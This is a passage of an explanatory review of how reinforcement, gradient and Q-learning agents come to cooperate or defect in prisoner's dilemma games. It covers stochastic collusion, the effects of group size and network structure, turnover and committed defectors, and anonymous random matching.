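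In a self-correcting equilibrium, the players keep being rewarded and disappointed, but the expected changes cancel out and small deviations tend to shrink. Its position in the worked game takes only a little algebra. If both players cooperate with probability p, they make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², and p then rises by (1 − p) · l/2. They make different choices with probability 2p(1 − p), and p then falls by p · l. The expected rise equals the expected fall when

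p² + (1 − p)² = 4p²

which gives p ≈ 0.37. The learning rate drops out, so fast and slow learners are drawn to the same point. Here both players cooperate in only about one round in seven, and each earns about 1.7 per round on average, against 3 under full cooperation.

Which self-reinforcing equilibria exist depends on the aspiration level:

| Aspiration level | Self-reinforcing equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma | Eventual outcome if nobody makes mistakes |
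|---|---|---|
| Below S | All four combinations | Any of the four |
| Between S and P | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Either of the two |
| Between P and R | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |
| Above R | None | No lasting outcome; the starting point stops mattering |

The case-based agents also did best with an aspiration level just above P. The result is stronger for Bush–Mosteller learners, because a pair with aspirations between P and R ends in mutual cooperation with probability 1, though this may take a very long time.

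### Stochastic collusion

Even near full cooperation, the players' probability of cooperating falls on average. Suppose both players in the worked game cooperate with probability 0.99. In 98% of cases they both cooperate, and the probability rises to 0.9925. In nearly 2% of cases one of them defects, and the probability drops to about 0.5 for both. The expected probability after the round is therefore 0.983.

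A pair can still escape from 0.37 to full cooperation by luck. Every round of mutual cooperation moves each player's probability of cooperating a quarter of the way from its current value to 1. The risk of defection shrinks fast enough that a run of cooperation has a real chance of never ending. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that two players who each cooperate with probability 0.9 and have a learning rate of 0.5 have a 44% chance of cooperating in every round from then on. This process is called stochastic collusion. The players never agree on anything or respond to each other's strategy, but a lucky series of joint choices satisfies both of them until neither has reason to change.

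"Lock-in" is a slightly loose description, because under the model's rules a probability of cooperating that starts between 0 and 1 can never reach exactly 1, so defection always remains possible, however unlikely. Even so, every run in some of Macy and Flache's experiments locked into mutual cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues suggest that rounding in the computer may explain runs that seem to have reached 1.

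### Slow learners wait much longer

The escape takes much longer when the learning rate is low. Izquierdo and colleagues ran the game from the worked example 1,000 times at each of two learning rates, with both players starting at a 0.5 probability of cooperating. At a rate of 0.5, almost every pair was nearly certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At a rate of 1/16, the players' probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

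An unbroken run of matching choices would raise a fast learner's probability of cooperating from 0.37 to 0.9 in seven rounds, but a slow learner would need about 58. Stochastic collusion depends on this kind of luck, which small learning steps average out. Both kinds of pair would eventually cooperate, but someone who watched the slow learners for two million rounds would reasonably conclude that they had settled on cooperating about a third of the time.

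*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* reports something similar for temporal-difference learners, the family that includes Q-learning. Noise in what the agents learn from is critical for cooperation to emerge. But random variation in their actions can undermine cooperation, because the most robust cooperative strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, is stable only if the agents explore little.

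### Does lock-in survive mistakes?

To test this, Izquierdo and colleagues gave each player a small probability of taking the unintended action. Strictly speaking, lock-in does not survive these mistakes. However rare they are, someone eventually makes one, so the chance that a pair will cooperate forever becomes zero. At a learning rate of 0.5, one mistaken defection lowers both players' probability of cooperating from nearly 1 to about 0.5.

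But full cooperation still attracts the players. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one mistake per player in 1,000 rounds, a pair repeatedly lost cooperation and soon regained it. With a rate of 0.25, a mistake reduced cooperation less at first, but the pair usually took much longer to recover and spent more time around 0.37. How much a pair cooperates depends on how its recovery time compares with the time between mistakes. At this error rate, one of the two players makes a mistake about every 500 rounds. That gives fast learners time to recover, but it is far too short for the learners that had not escaped after two million rounds.

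Mistakes are far more damaging to cooperation when the aspiration level is lower. At 0.5, a payoff of 1 is satisfying, so mutual defection is also self-reinforcing. Pairs that started with a cooperation probability of 0.9 and made no mistakes ended in mutual cooperation about 70% of the time and in mutual defection about 30%. In simulations with occasional mistakes, mutual defection appeared to be the only outcome that persists as mistakes become rare. As with the case-based agents, a mistake by one player is enough to disrupt mutual cooperation, but mutual defection is disrupted only when both players make a mistake at the same time.

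Mistakes also make the long-run distribution of behaviour independent of where the players started, as Izquierdo and colleagues proved in an earlier paper. A temporary shock therefore cannot permanently ruin such a pair's cooperation, but a long history of cooperation does not permanently protect it either.

*Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2012) studies agents whose aspiration levels move towards the payoffs they receive instead of staying fixed. Without mistakes, two such agents that start with aspirations below P stay in mutual defection, but a single mistaken cooperation can get them out. The table shows an example with the paper's payoffs (T = 5, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0). Each new aspiration level is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff, and for simplicity a dissatisfied agent always switches.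 Both aspiration levels start just under 2.

| Round | First agent | Second agent | Payoffs | Aspiration levels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates by mistake | Defects | 0, 5 | 1.80, 2.30 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 2, 2 | 1.82, 2.27 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.14, 2.04 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 2, 2 | 2.12, 2.04 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4, 4 | 2.31, 2.23 |

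After the third round, both agents' aspirations exceed the payoff from mutual defection, so the next mutual defection leads both to cooperate. With these payoffs, this escape works if aspirations adapt slowly enough, with less than about 18% of the weight on the latest payoff. Tanabe and Masuda also find that once cooperation is established, a mistaken defection usually leads both agents to defect once and then cooperate again. Their agents recover much faster than learners that adjust by half-steps or less because they react strongly to each payoff.

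### A defector or a newcomer as partner

These two-player simulations keep the same learners together throughout, so the results below on replacing a partner are derived from the update rule.

A committed defector exploits the learner with an aspiration level of 2 for as long as the defector stays. The learner gets 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects. Both payoffs are below its aspiration level, so it becomes less likely to repeat whichever action it just took. The expected changes cancel out when it cooperates about 40% of the time. It then earns about 0.6 per round, less than the 1 it would get by always defecting, while the defector earns about 2.2. A case-based agent with the same aspiration level and a memory length of one would have lost at most three rounds.

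However, the Bush–Mosteller learner recovers better when the defector leaves and another learner arrives. It still cooperates fairly often, and the new pair can reach mutual cooperation as any other pair would. Lowering the aspiration level to 0.5 reverses the trade-off. A payoff of 1 then satisfies the learner, so it soon defects against the defector and may remain in mutual defection with its next partner.

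Aspiration levels that adjust to past payoffs could ease this conflict. Suppose an agent of the kind in the last table had grown used to a payoff of 4 and then met a committed defector. It would alternate between cooperating and defecting while its aspiration level fell. After six exploited rounds, the level would be below 2, and the agent would defect from then on. A later partner's mistaken cooperation could restart cooperation, as the table shows. Tanabe and Masuda did not test this sequence, because their agents reset both their aspiration level and their probability of cooperating whenever they meet a new opponent.

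Now suppose the replacement is an ordinary learner that initially cooperates with probability 0.5, while the veteran is almost certain to cooperate. Both have a learning rate of 0.5 and a fixed aspiration level of 2. The replacement has only about a 9% chance of never defecting. If it defects in the first round, its probability of cooperating falls to 0.25 and the veteran's falls to about 0.5, so the veteran loses most of what it had learned. A replacement that starts with a 0.9 probability of cooperating has about a 66% chance of never defecting.

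Replacement therefore interrupts cooperation more often than it does among the case-based agents, where half of all replacements cause no disruption, but cooperation can recover. If replacements are thousands of rounds apart, fast learners will cooperate most of the time, because they need only a few hundred rounds to lock in again. Slow learners would not have locked in again before the next newcomer arrived.

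### More players must be lucky at once

Stochastic collusion becomes harder as more players have to cooperate by chance in the same round. If each player cooperates independently with probability 0.37, two players both cooperate with probability 0.37² ≈ 0.14, or about once in seven rounds. Ten players all cooperate with probability 0.37¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005, or about once in 21,000 rounds. Lock-in requires several such rounds in a row.

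These figures only illustrate the mechanism. The value of 0.37 is for the two-player game, and the self-correcting equilibrium moves when the number of players changes, because the payoffs that satisfy or disappoint each player change too. It may also be enough for most of the group to cooperate. If seven cooperators out of ten were enough to satisfy everyone, players who each cooperated independently with probability 0.37 would produce at least seven cooperators about once in 28 rounds.

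Macy and Flache (2009), in *Social dynamics from the bottom up*, report that, as expected, learning models predict more cooperation in small, densely clustered neighbourhoods than in large random networks. They attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating the random walk from the self-correcting equilibrium to the cooperative one. However, neighbours in the large random networks also have less repeated contact, since two strangers might never meet again, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The 2002 experiments behind the explanation used two-player games, so they cannot show how quickly lock-in becomes rarer as a single group grows.

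Macy and Flache add that models of forward-looking players predict the same pattern for a different reason: these players care about their reputation and about future payoffs from their neighbours. The distinction matters when strangers arrive, because a public record of a newcomer's past behaviour might reassure a forward-looking player, but a Bush–Mosteller learner could not use it.

Slips are also more frequent in a larger group, though each may do less harm. If each player makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, a group of ten sees one about every 100 rounds, while a pair sees one about every 500. In the four-player public goods game with a factor of 2, three contributors still get 1.5 each when the fourth player free-rides and gets 2.5. If everyone's aspiration level is 1.4, all four are satisfied, so this exploitation is also a self-reinforcing equilibrium by the definition above. That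 is impossible in the two-player game with an aspiration level of 2. A committed defector could take the free-rider's place without destroying cooperation among the other three.

### Fixed and reshuffled neighbours

Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, tested how much it matters that learners keep the same neighbours. They placed 100 Bush–Mosteller learners on a ring. In the fixed version, each learner kept the same place. In the reshuffled version, all 100 moved to random places after every round, which changed their neighbours but not the shape of the network.

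Each agent plays the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma, with its neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour and gives each of them a benefit b, and a defector pays and gives nothing. An agent must take the same action towards all its neighbours, and its payoff is the average over them. The main simulations used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Neighbours per agent | 2 |
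| Benefit and cost | 6 and 1, or 2 and 1 |
| Initial probability of cooperating | 0.8 |
| Aspiration level | 1 |
| Chance of a mistaken action | 5% per agent per round |
| Length | 50 rounds |
| Simulations averaged | 1,000 |

The agents cooperated more on the fixed ring, where they kept the same neighbours, than on the reshuffled one when the benefit was 6, but not when it was 2.

The aspiration level may explain part of this contrast. When the benefit is 2, a cooperator whose neighbours both cooperate gets 2 − 1 = 1, which equals its aspiration level, so cooperation never produces a positive stimulus on either ring. When the benefit is 6, a cooperator gets 5 if both neighbours cooperate and 2 if only one does, and both payoffs exceed its aspiration level. But Ezaki and Masuda also varied the aspiration level and the mistake rate, averaging over the first 25 rounds. The two rings differed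 little at any setting when the benefit was 2, but the fixed ring did better over a fairly wide range of settings when it was 6, so the result doesn't depend on one aspiration level.

The advantage shrank as the number of neighbours grew. With two neighbours, one agent's cooperation adds 6/2 = 3 to a neighbour's payoff, while with six neighbours it adds only 1. The larger payoff strengthens whatever the neighbour was doing. If the neighbour was cooperating, it becomes more likely to cooperate again in the next round, which benefits the agent that helped it on a fixed ring but usually benefits someone else on a reshuffled one.

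Where the fixed ring did better, cooperators also tended to be next to other cooperators. Ezaki and Masuda measured this by comparing how often the neighbours of cooperators and the neighbours of defectors cooperated. On the reshuffled ring, the difference was close to zero at every setting. The pattern agrees with a laboratory experiment they set out to explain, in which people cooperated more on fixed networks if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

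Reshuffling is a severe form of turnover in that it replaces an agent's neighbours after every round, but nobody leaves the population, and every new neighbour has been learning in the same game for just as long. The simulations therefore isolate the effect of lacking repeated contact and don't test the effect of inexperienced newcomers. Each group also spent the whole simulation with either fixed or reshuffled neighbours, so none first learned to cooperate with fixed neighbours and then lost them. The agents began with a cooperation probability of 0.8, which Ezaki and Masuda chose to resemble people's behaviour in experiments, so the advantage of the fixed ring may lie as much in preserving initial cooperation as in helping agents to learn it.

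Under random reshuffling, individuals also cannot choose their neighbours. In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more when they can cut links with some partners and form links with others. Ezaki and Masuda suggest that reinforcement learning might also explain this effect, but their agents could not choose their neighbours.

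## Large populations of gradient learners and Q-learners

Aspiration learners find cooperation by luck, and they need more luck in larger groups. Other learners don't have to wait for luck, because they work out which change of strategy would raise their payoff. Researchers have simulated these learners by the thousand. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), every agent plays a long repeated prisoner's dilemma with every other agent. All agents then adjust their strategies at the same time, each in the direction that raises its own average payoff fastest. This method, called gradient ascent, is selfish, and it is also short-sighted because each agent ignores how the others will respond to its change.

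### When more cooperation pays

The agents play the donation game, with a benefit b larger than the cost c. A strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity, p, is the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected. The degree of reciprocity, r = p − q, is how much the partner's last move changes the probability of cooperating.

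| Strategy | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 − c/b | c/b |

Suppose a learner cooperates in a share x of all rounds. Its partner, with reciprocity p₂ and forgiveness q₂, then cooperates in a share

y = p₂ · x + q₂ · (1 − x) = q₂ + r₂ · x

and the learner's average payoff per round is

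b · y − c · x = b · q₂ + (b · r₂ − c) · x

The learner controls only x, so cooperating more raises its payoff if the partner's degree of reciprocity, r₂, exceeds c/b. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Against a partner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, ten extra acts of cooperation cost 5 and bring back seven acts, worth 7. Against a partner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, they bring back only three, so a selfish learner has no reason to cooperate, even though this partner is kinder than the first.

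The same reasoning gives the slope of the payoff in each direction. Slightly rearranged, the formulas of Wolfe and Plotkin are

slope for reciprocity = (b · r₂ − c) · y / (1 − r₁ · r₂)

slope for forgiveness = (b · r₂ − c) · (1 − y) / (1 − r₁ · r₂)

where r₁ is the learner's own degree of reciprocity. The first factor determines whether cooperating more pays. The second reflects how often the probability in question comes into play, since reciprocity matters only after the partner cooperates and forgiveness only after it defects. The denominator accounts for the way each change echoes back and forth between the players. The learner averages the slopes over the whole population, multiplies them by its learning rate and adds the results to p and q. Both probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small rate of error.

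### From random strategies to generous tit-for-tat

The main simulations had 2,500 agents with random starting strategies, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, the population approached generous tit-for-tat.

Both populations start by becoming less cooperative. The average degree of reciprocity among random strategies is 0, well below the threshold, so every agent gains by lowering both its reciprocity and its forgiveness. If the learning rates vary, the fast learners soon defect almost always, while the slow ones have hardly changed. Most partners now defect, so y is close to 0 and the slope for reciprocity is nearly zero. A slow learner that started with high reciprocity therefore loses its forgiveness but keeps most of its reciprocity,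 and ends up close to tit-for-tat. If the rates are equal, no agents learn slowly enough relative to the rest to keep high reciprocity.

Eventually all agents have the lowest possible forgiveness and differ only in reciprocity. The equal-rate population is then more reciprocal on average, but the varied-rate population has the most reciprocal agents, which matters more. By the paper's formula, when there are only unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, a defector gains from becoming more reciprocal once tit-for-tat players make up more than about a third of the population. The tit-for-tat players start to become more forgiving before that point, because they gain much more from cooperating with one another.

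Wolfe and Plotkin tested this account by changing the learning rates at that point. They found that early differences in learning speed had already determined the outcome. The population that started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after switching to equal rates, provided those were low enough, and the population that started with equal rates still ended in defection after switching to varied ones.

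In the varied-rate population, cooperation then spreads from the reciprocators to the rest. Forgiveness rises too, but only up to a point, because a more forgiving agent has a lower degree of reciprocity. Once forgiveness reaches about 0.5, the degree of reciprocity has fallen to c/b, and no agent gains by cooperating more or less. By step 5,800, all agents had the highest possible reciprocity, and their forgiveness averaged 0.41. Later, a few agents began to exploit the most forgiving ones, the others became slightly less forgiving in response, and these swings gradually died down. Two generous tit-for-tat players each earn 0.499 per round, out of a possible 0.4995, while two unconditional defectors earn 0.0005.

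Populations with equal learning rates also approached generous tit-for-tat when the researchers added a little random noise to every strategy update. Similar noise did not keep isolated pairs cooperating. Of 1,000 such pairs, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240. This noise changes the strategy itself, unlike the aspiration learners' random mistakes, which change a single action.

### Groups of 10, 100 and 1,000

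Wolfe and Plotkin also compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with 25 populations for each combination of benefit-to-cost ratio and spread of learning rates. Populations of ten with the same settings often ended differently, some in cooperation and others in defection, while nearly all populations of 1,000 with the same settings ended the same way. Higher benefits favoured cooperation at every size, and at some intermediate benefits only populations with widely varying learning rates could sustain it.

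A large population makes the outcome more predictable. Chance is less likely to prevent cooperation where conditions favour it, or to produce cooperation where they favour defection. This is because the outcome depends on how many reciprocal agents survive the early decline, and that number varies more, relative to its average, in a small population. If, for example, one agent in a hundred is both slow and reciprocal enough to survive, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of containing such an agent, while a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains one and will usually have around ten.

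Two features limit what this comparison can show about growth. The researchers assembled each group separately, so no established group had to absorb new members. Each agent also plays a separate two-player game with every other agent, so the return on cooperation does not shrink as the group grows, unlike in a public goods game with a fixed multiplication factor. Separate games also let a learner respond to one partner's defection without hurting the others.

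### Small shocks

To test whether cooperation recovers, Wolfe and Plotkin started 250 agents at generous tit-for-tat and moved a random share of them, from 1% to 100%, a small random distance from that strategy. They ran this test 500 times with equal learning rates and 500 times with varied ones. No agent returned to the highest level of reciprocity in any run with equal rates, while every agent did in every run with varied rates.

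Generous tit-for-tat is fragile because its degree of reciprocity lies exactly at the threshold, c/b. If all agents become even slightly more forgiving, their reciprocity falls below c/b, and each gains by cooperating less. Agents that share a strategy and learn at equal rates all respond in the same way, so they stay below the threshold. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that such a population can never recover if the learning rate is not too high. In a simulation, increasing forgiveness by one millionth was enough to lead the population to defection. When learning rates vary, cooperation still declines at first, but the slow learners preserve enough reciprocity to bring the fast learners back.

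These shocks change existing agents' strategies by at most 0.01, far less than a typical newcomer's strategy would differ from the group's. If newcomers with random strategies replaced the entire population at once, they would be in the same position as the original agents at the start of the main simulation, so they should also reach generous tit-for-tat if their learning rates vary. But if all the newcomers were unconditional defectors, none would gain by cooperating, and the population would keep defecting. The paper does not test what happens when newcomers arrive a few at a time, and these two cases do not settle it.

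### What a committed defector does to a learner

The paper does not test committed defectors either, but its supplement gives the slopes for a learner facing a population that always defects. Partners in that population have a degree of reciprocity of 0 and cooperate only by mistake, so the slopes are −c · 0.001 for reciprocity and −c · 0.999 for forgiveness. Inserting the paper's cost of 0.5 into these formulas gives slopes of about −0.0005 for reciprocity and −0.5 for forgiveness, which are calculated values and not simulation results. The change in one step is the slope multiplied by the learning rate.

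Take a generous tit-for-tat player with a learning rate of 0.2 that now meets only committed defectors:

| Learning steps | Reciprocity | Forgiveness | Learner's payoff per round | Defector's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9990 | 0.499 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.9989 | 0.399 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.9985 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At first, the defector earns as much as a cooperator would, because generous tit-for-tat gives every partner the same payoff whatever the partner does. The defection therefore lowers only the learner's payoff. Within five steps, the learner has stopped forgiving and the exploitation is nearly over.

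Unlike the case-based agents, which never cooperate again in a situation where a defector has exploited them, this learner would still reciprocate cooperation. If a generous tit-for-tat player replaced the defector after five steps, the learner would cooperate in about 99.5% of rounds even before adjusting its strategy. Its degree of reciprocity would fall below 0.5 only after about 5,000 steps with defectors, and it would then no longer give a selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

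In a mixed population, the learner averages this push with those from its other partners. A single defector among 2,500 agents lowers the slope for forgiveness by only 0.0002. But if all the other agents play generous tit-for-tat, they contribute no push, so even one defector makes the average push favour less forgiveness. As forgiveness falls, the learners' degree of reciprocity rises above c/b and they begin to push one another back towards cooperation. The formulas therefore give only the first push. The long-run outcome would depend on the share of defectors and on how all the learners respond.

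### Changing partners after every learning step

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, had already found that selfish learners can learn to cooperate in a large population even when they fail to do so in fixed pairs. They simulated 1,000 gradient learners, first in 500 fixed pairs and then with new random partners before every learning step. The payoffs were 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Most fixed pairs ended near mutual defection. In the randomly paired population, the average payoff first fell, then rose to 3 as all agents learned to cooperate.

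Each encounter is a repeated game that lasts 10,000 rounds on average, so an agent has plenty of time to reward or punish its partner, and reciprocity works in the usual way. The encounters are brief only in terms of learning, because both players adjust their strategies once after the game and then move on. Each agent therefore learns from different partners' strategies over time.

In a fixed pair, the outcome depends on the two agents' starting strategies. Two unconditional cooperators learn to defect, because each can exploit the other without punishment, while two tit-for-tat players stay cooperative. Once a pair has learned to defect, neither agent meets a new partner who could make cooperation worthwhile again. In a mixed population, most agents also drift towards defection, but a few stay close to tit-for-tat. When the defectors later meet them, they gain by becoming more cooperative.

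A larger population helps here because the starting strategies are random and the partners keep changing. It contains a greater variety of strategies, and its members are less likely to meet the same partner twice in a row. If the pairs were fixed, adding agents would only add more pairs that fail independently. McAvoy and colleagues point out that neither size nor new partners could help if every agent started as an unconditional defector.

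All these learners had the same learning rate, a condition that led to defection in the later study. This may be partly because agents in Wolfe and Plotkin's model average over all partners before adjusting, so defectors can cancel out the effect of reciprocators completely. When an agent instead adjusts after each partner, meeting a reciprocator can still raise its forgiveness, and meeting a defector can't lower forgiveness that is already at its minimum.

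McAvoy and colleagues also split the 1,000 agents into groups of different sizes, with random pairing inside each group. Groups only slightly larger than two did not reliably reach the best payoff, and the researchers found no simple size threshold above which they would. Mixing also does not help in every game. When mutual defection gave a payoff of 3 and mutual cooperation 4, neither fixed pairs nor the mixed population efficiently reached the highest average payoff. In the battle of the sexes, two players do best if one gets its way and the other gives in. Fixed pairs quickly came close to the best average payoff in this game because they can settle who gives in. The mixed population struggled because an agent with a new partner each time cannot rely on that.

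### Many agents with one shared policy

Gradient learners can calculate exactly how a small change of strategy would affect their payoff. Q-learners have to estimate the effects of their actions by trying them, and this exploration also disturbs what their neighbours are learning. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studied this problem with 900 agents on a grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All agents chose their actions with the same neural network, which learned from everyone's experience. Its only inputs were an agent's own last move and those of its neighbours.

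Exploration started strong and gradually declined during training. The researchers varied the strength of exploration, switched learning off after 95,000 steps and measured cooperation over the next 5,000. The frozen policy cooperated less when the agents had explored more during training, and cooperation collapsed at lower levels of exploration when the payoffs were harsher. At high levels of exploration, the network assigned almost the same value to cooperating and defecting.

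Population size made little difference. Grids of 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents showed nearly the same decline, though agents in the larger grids cooperated slightly less when exploration was weak. The result is limited because each agent had four neighbours at every size, so the group it played in did not grow with the population, and because the populations were trained separately.

Weng and Lee blame the shared network, which has to learn from agents in different situations while all of them are changing. When they added the current exploration level and training progress as inputs, cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. This supports the idea that the network lacked information about when an experience happened. Weng and Lee also split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, but this evidence is weaker. Collapse followed a more favourable pattern at high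 exploration, but the split agents cooperated much less to begin with. The threshold for collapse also differed, at 15% cooperation for the split agents and 55% for the fully shared network.

If the agents shared a policy, ordinary turnover should do little harm to cooperation. A replacement would run the same network as its predecessor, and after one round it would have the same information about its neighbours. A newcomer with a different policy could still disrupt cooperation, but the study tested neither kind of replacement.

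### How many neighbours?

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, gave each of 2,500 agents its own Q-table and varied the number of neighbours from one to twelve. Each agent saw how many of its neighbours had cooperated in the last round, then took one action towards all of them. Its payoff was the average over these games, so the number of neighbours did not directly change the size of the payoff. After two million rounds, cooperation was highest with three neighbours. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most agents have few, agents with four neighbours cooperated most, and the hubs almost never did.

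Even at its peak, cooperation was modest. Agents with three neighbours typically cooperated for about six rounds in a row and then defected for about fifteen. Agents with one neighbour cooperated only when exploring. Agents with twelve cooperated for only one round at a time and switched actions often, as if they had not settled on a policy.

Cooperation declines in the largest neighbourhoods because they have more possible states, some of which an agent rarely experiences. With twelve neighbours, the Q-table has thirteen rows, and the agent rarely updates those for mostly cooperative neighbourhoods. Consistent with this, a higher learning rate, which gives each experience more weight, increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods but reduced it in small ones. Patience mattered more than neighbourhood size or learning rate. With a discount factor of 0.7 or less, there was almost no cooperation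 at any neighbourhood size.

Ku and colleagues attribute the low cooperation in very small neighbourhoods to a lack of information. On the grid, a simpler reason may be that an agent's neighbours often aren't responding to it, which rules out reciprocity. Each agent picks its neighbours at random from those nearby, apparently without having to be picked in return. If so, when each agent has one neighbour, the chance that this neighbour is also responding to it is only one in four. With three neighbours, the chance is three in four for each. This would not explain the peak on scale-free networks, where links normally run both ways.

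*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) also found that more neighbours meant less cooperation. The study used 32 deep Q-learners, each with its own neural network, on 300 graphs. In each interaction, an agent met a random neighbour, saw that neighbour's last move and chose its own. Most populations ended in complete mutual defection on random graphs where each possible link existed with probability above 0.2, which is more than about six neighbours per agent on average.

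Defection was also more common when the average path between two agents was shorter, even if the average number of neighbours stayed the same. Son and colleagues suggest that short paths help defection to spread. Weng and Lee's results only partly agree. They found very low cooperation on small-world networks, which have some long-range links, but cooperation on random networks in which everyone had exactly four neighbours was as high as on the grid. (In their abstract, they wrongly describe cooperation as failing on random networks in general.) Rewiring a small-world network usually leaves agents with unequal numbers of neighbours, which may partly explain the defection in both studies.

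The length of encounters may explain why having many partners was harmful in Son and colleagues' study, while McAvoy and colleagues' learners did best when partners changed constantly. McAvoy and colleagues' learners played thousands of rounds with each partner before moving on, so a partner could repay cooperation or punish defection within the same encounter. Son and colleagues' agents make one move and may then meet someone else. With more neighbours, an agent that cooperates is less likely to meet the agent it helped next, and its reward for cooperating depends increasingly on what other agents do.

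## Repeated games among anonymous strangers

Son and colleagues' agents changed partners constantly, but each could see its current partner's last move. Economists have long studied a harder case called anonymous random matching. In each round, players are paired at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once, and no player can recognise a partner or look up what that partner did before. Tit-for-tat can't work here, because a player who retaliated would usually punish someone other than the player who defected.

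This research is mostly about which behaviour could be an equilibrium, not how agents would learn it. It is still relevant here because agents that keep learning may abandon cooperation that is not an equilibrium.

### Contagious punishment

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members know nothing beyond their own experience. Each player follows a simple rule:

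1. Cooperate in the first round.
2. Keep cooperating as long as nobody has defected in any of your own matches.
3. After the first defection, by you or a partner, defect against everyone from then on.

Defection then spreads from player to player. Suppose A defects against B in a population of 12. Unless they meet again in the next round, both defect against new partners, and four players then know of a defection. This number can at most double each round, so defection needs at least four rounds to reach everyone. A gains at first by exploiting cooperators but soon meets few of them.

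The rule is an equilibrium only if fear of the contagion outweighs the gain from starting it and a player who has met a defector is willing to spread the defection. The player may be unwilling because cooperating a little longer would slow the contagion and leave more cooperators to exploit later.

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, calculated both conditions for a population of 12. For the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, their figures imply that fear of contagion deters defection once the discount factor reaches about 0.70. But at 0.99 the second condition fails, because such patient players would rather slow the spread of defection. Ellison (1994) showed that sufficiently patient players can avoid this problem by using a milder form of the punishment.

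The threat weakens as the population grows, because the contagion takes longer to get back to the player who started it. In a population of 1,000, the first defector still has at least about a 97% chance of meeting a cooperator in the sixth round. Even if the contagion spreads as fast as possible, deterrence requires a discount factor of at least 0.88 in a population of 1,000 and at least 0.94 in a population of a million, compared with only 1/3 for a fixed pair. The requirement rises slowly because the time the contagion needs grows with the logarithm of the population. But for any fixed discount factor, the threat fails once the population is large enough.

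A newcomer who follows the rule starts by cooperating and needs no knowledge of the group's history, so replacing members with such newcomers does not harm a cooperating population. But a newcomer who always defects starts the contagion in its first round. Ellison warned that with one such player, "contagious strategies would not support cooperation".

### The theorem about committed defectors

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that in a large population no other strategy solves the problem either. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

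- **Anonymity.** A player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action.
- **Committed players.** Each player is either rational or committed to one action, here defection.
- **A dominant margin.** In any round, a defector gets more than a cooperator in the same population by at least some fixed amount *c*, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- **Smooth uncertainty.** Nobody knows exactly how many players are committed, and any given number is about as likely as that number plus one.

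Stated exactly, the last assumption compares two probability distributions. The first is a rational player's distribution over the number of other players who are committed. The second is the same distribution shifted up by one, as if there were one more committed player. Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. The uncertainty is smooth if Δ approaches zero as the population grows, as it does, for example, when each player independently has a 1% chance of being committed.

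The theorem says that in every Nash equilibrium

rational players' rate of cooperation ≤ Δ · (1 + c) / c

where the rate gives later rounds less weight, in line with the discount factor. The limit itself does not depend on the discount factor, so more patience cannot raise it. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, *c* is about 0.25 in a large population, and the limit is about five times Δ. This gives the following upper limits on cooperation:

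| Population | Each player has a 1% chance of being committed | Each player has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No limit | 64% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 2% |

The proof considers a rational player who imitates the committed defectors. Suppose rational players usually cooperate in a population of 100,000 that probably contains about 1,000 committed defectors. If one rational player defects in every round, the population behaves exactly as if it contained one more committed defector. Since 1,001 committed defectors are about as likely as 1,000, the other players' behaviour stays almost the same on average. The imitator loses very little from their response and gains the extra payoff from defecting in every round in which it would have cooperated. Rational players can therefore cooperate only rarely in equilibrium.

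The theorem holds even if everyone can observe all past actions, because under anonymity no punishment can single out the defector. It also covers public goods games such as the one Willis and colleagues use, in which a free-rider always gets exactly one unit more than a contributor in the same group.

The table shows how much the result depends on population size. In a population of 100 with a 1% chance of commitment, the theorem rules out nothing. It also applies only to equilibria, and learners may spend a long time out of equilibrium.

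### Removing anonymity or uncertainty

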